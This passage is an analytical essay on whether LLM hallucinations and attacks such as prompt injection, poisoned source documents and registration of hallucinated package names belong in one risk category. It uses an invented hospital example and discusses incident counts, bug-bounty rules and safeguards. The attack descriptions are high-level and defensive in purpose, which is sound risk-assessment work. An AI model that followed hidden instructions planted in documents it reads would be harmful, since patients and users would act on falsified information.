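That may be true, but a low count of injections can't prove it, because the count would also be low if few attackers had tried or victims hadn't noticed. Records of attempted injections, including failed ones, would help separate these explanations. The count for misinformation is also biased, because some hallucinations are unusually public, such as the fake cases that judges describe in their decisions, whereas a company that suffers an injection may prefer to keep quiet.

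Counting incidents also understates the harm from rare disasters. If the invented hospital reported each ordinary harmful error separately and a whole attack as one event, it would log 30 ordinary errors a year and one attack every 50 years, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. Measured by harmful errors per year, the ratio is 30 to 9. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. A hospital needs both, but should adjust the incident counts for severity before using them in comparisons.

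OWASP's current definition of misinformation includes output credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or another program's action. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. Suppose the hospital's summaries changed prescriptions automatically, with nobody reading them first. All 150 serious fabrications would take effect each year instead of 30, and the average toll of attacks would rise from 9 to 45.

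### Testing and reporting

A hazard analysis needs a large random sample of real work. In the example, serious fabrications occur in 0.15 per cent of summaries, so a sample of 1,000 would contain 1.5 of them on average, with a 22 per cent chance of containing none. A sample of 10,000 would contain only about 15.

In a test against deliberate attacks, a tester may succeed in planting a false diagnosis within an hour. This shows that the attack is possible, but not that anyone will attempt it. If the tester fails, a more skilled attacker might still succeed. Published benchmarks don't resolve this uncertainty. Iyer and colleagues found that three leading security benchmarks covered at most 6 of the 24 combinations in their grid, with no overlap between the test of harmful outputs and the two tests of agents.

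Some developers have kept hallucinations out of their bug bounties, the programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, its rules excluded hallucinations and other problems with a model's answers unless they also had a verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. Under Google's rules from the same year, hallucinations and factual errors were to be reported through its ordinary feedback channel. Companies often revise such rules, so these are better evidence of how the developers reasoned in 2023 than of what they would pay for now.

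Excluding hallucinations from bug bounties makes sense for most false answers, because a bounty rewards finding a particular flaw that engineers can fix, and anyone can easily produce many hallucinations. But the exclusion works poorly for package names that several models repeatedly invent. Such a name is specific, easy to reproduce and useful to a criminal, yet the damage would be to a programmer's computer, not the model developer's own service. A developer could accept reports of recurring invented names, web addresses or phone numbers that someone could register, and leave all other hallucinations to product feedback.

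If a hospital has one form for clinical errors and another for security breaches, a nurse who finds a false diagnosis in an LLM-generated summary has to guess the cause before anyone has investigated. The nurse will usually choose the clinical form, so the security team may never hear about an attack.

A single form would avoid this if it recorded the prompt, any retrieved documents, the model version and the full output, so that investigators could find the cause later. They could search other notes for the same falsehood. If it appeared in many, they would look for a shared source, such as a template, a leaflet or a software update.

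One event can also have more than one label. The OECD files the bixonimania experiment under both "safety" and "robustness & digital security" in its database. These labels are not the OECD's official view, but they fit a case in which planted papers led to false medical information.

### Who answers for the error

Calling a false summary an attack shifts attention to the attacker, who may be unknown or out of reach, while calling it a hallucination shifts attention to the software, as Feldman tried to do in court. Either label can distract from the hospital's own decisions, such as whether it tested the system, who it allowed to change its templates and how much time it gave staff to check the notes.

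A company can be liable even when nobody attacked its system. OWASP cites Air Canada, which lost a case after its chatbot gave travellers wrong information. Being attacked isn't automatically a defence. If a hospital knew that anyone could put hidden instructions into the documents its system read, and did nothing, a patient might reasonably blame the hospital for the result. The attacker's intent matters for punishing the attacker, but it doesn't determine whether the hospital took reasonable care.

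The framing also affects what counts as reasonable care. A hospital can show reasonable care against ordinary errors with measurements showing that staff kept the error rate low. Last year's low rate is poor evidence of care against an attacker, and the hospital would do better to show that it had limited what a successful attack could reach.

### Safeguards that work whatever the cause

OWASP's main recommendation in 2026, as Invicti quotes it, is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says more broadly that security teams should assume AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. The same controls serve both a hazard analysis, which covers failures, and a threat model,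 which covers attempts to fool the system.

| Safeguard | Ordinary fabrications | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining when support is missing | Helps | Helps in part: a forged source looks like support |
| Checking claims against an independent source | Helps | Helps, unless the attacker has reached that source too |
| Requiring approval before the system acts | Helps | Helps, if the approver looks at the evidence |
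| Trying updates in one department first | Helps with faulty updates | Helps if the attack arrives in an update |
| Training that penalizes guessing | Helps | Does little, except to reduce the invented names that attackers can register |
| Screening documents for hidden instructions | Does nothing | Helps |
| Restricting who can edit templates and training data | Does little | Helps |

Source checking needs the most care. OWASP's first listed remedy for misinformation in 2025 was to have the model retrieve information from trusted databases, but if an attacker plants a document in one, a false claim drawn from it would pass a check against that same database. The checker therefore needs a source the attacker is unlikely to control. For an invented diagnosis, this could be the original laboratory result instead of another summary.

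Limits on automatic action depend least on the cause of an error. A system that can draft a prescription but not send it can do less damage, whether it has made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth, also quoted by ReversingLabs, adds that engineers can enforce permissions with certainty even though a model's behaviour is probabilistic. If each department's system could reach only its own notes, and the attack in the example therefore affected 500 notes instead of 5,000, its harmful errors would fall from 450 to 45. That limit would not reduce the 30 ordinary errors, which are spread across the whole hospital.

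Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with much of this. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also restricts its ability to find and repair its own faults. He fears that companies will respond to OWASP's advice by adding more gates and approval steps, and would rather have systems that detect failures quickly and adapt to prevent repeats.

Approvals can probably become a formality, since a doctor who has to approve 80 drafts a day may stop reading them. Fast feedback would suit frequent errors, because the system can learn from each one. It suits rare attacks much less well, because the first failure may affect 5,000 notes. It also comes too late for an irreversible treatment. A hospital could reasonably require approval only for changes that are hard to undo and rely on monitoring for the rest.

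### One category or two

The best reason to separate attacks from intrinsic failures is that assessing them requires different evidence. The hospital can measure its ordinary error rate by reading enough notes, and the rate should hold until the software or the patients change. An attacker can adapt to the hospital's defences, so the past frequency of attacks is a poor guide to future risk. Many of the remedies also differ. Chen and colleagues put hallucination, poisoning and prompt injection under one heading, but they pair poisoning with data cleaning, injection with adversarial training and output filters, and hallucination with human feedback and extra training data. The distinction is useful if even researchers who favour a single heading need separate defences.

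If every hallucination counted as an attack, a developer whose model guesses too often could claim to be a victim. A security team that had to investigate all 1,500 ordinary fabrications a year might also miss the few that someone had planted.

The best argument for merging the two categories is that a patient suffers the same harm whatever the cause. Separate categories also leave gaps between departments, because the quality team may assume that security handles planted documents, and the security team may leave false statements to the quality team. OWASP's vote suggests that this happens, since practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom even though it kept appearing in incident records. Attackers benefit from such gaps. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register it and turn an ordinary error into an attack without altering the model.

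Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different steps of an assessment. The likelihoods of ordinary errors and of attacks need separate estimates, made by people with different skills. The harm from both belongs in one total, because otherwise a safeguard that helps with both will look second-best to each team, as the second check did in the hospital's sums. Combining the harms this way requires someone with authority over both budgets. In a hospital where the clinical-safety officer and the head of security report to different directors, perhaps no one would propose the second check.
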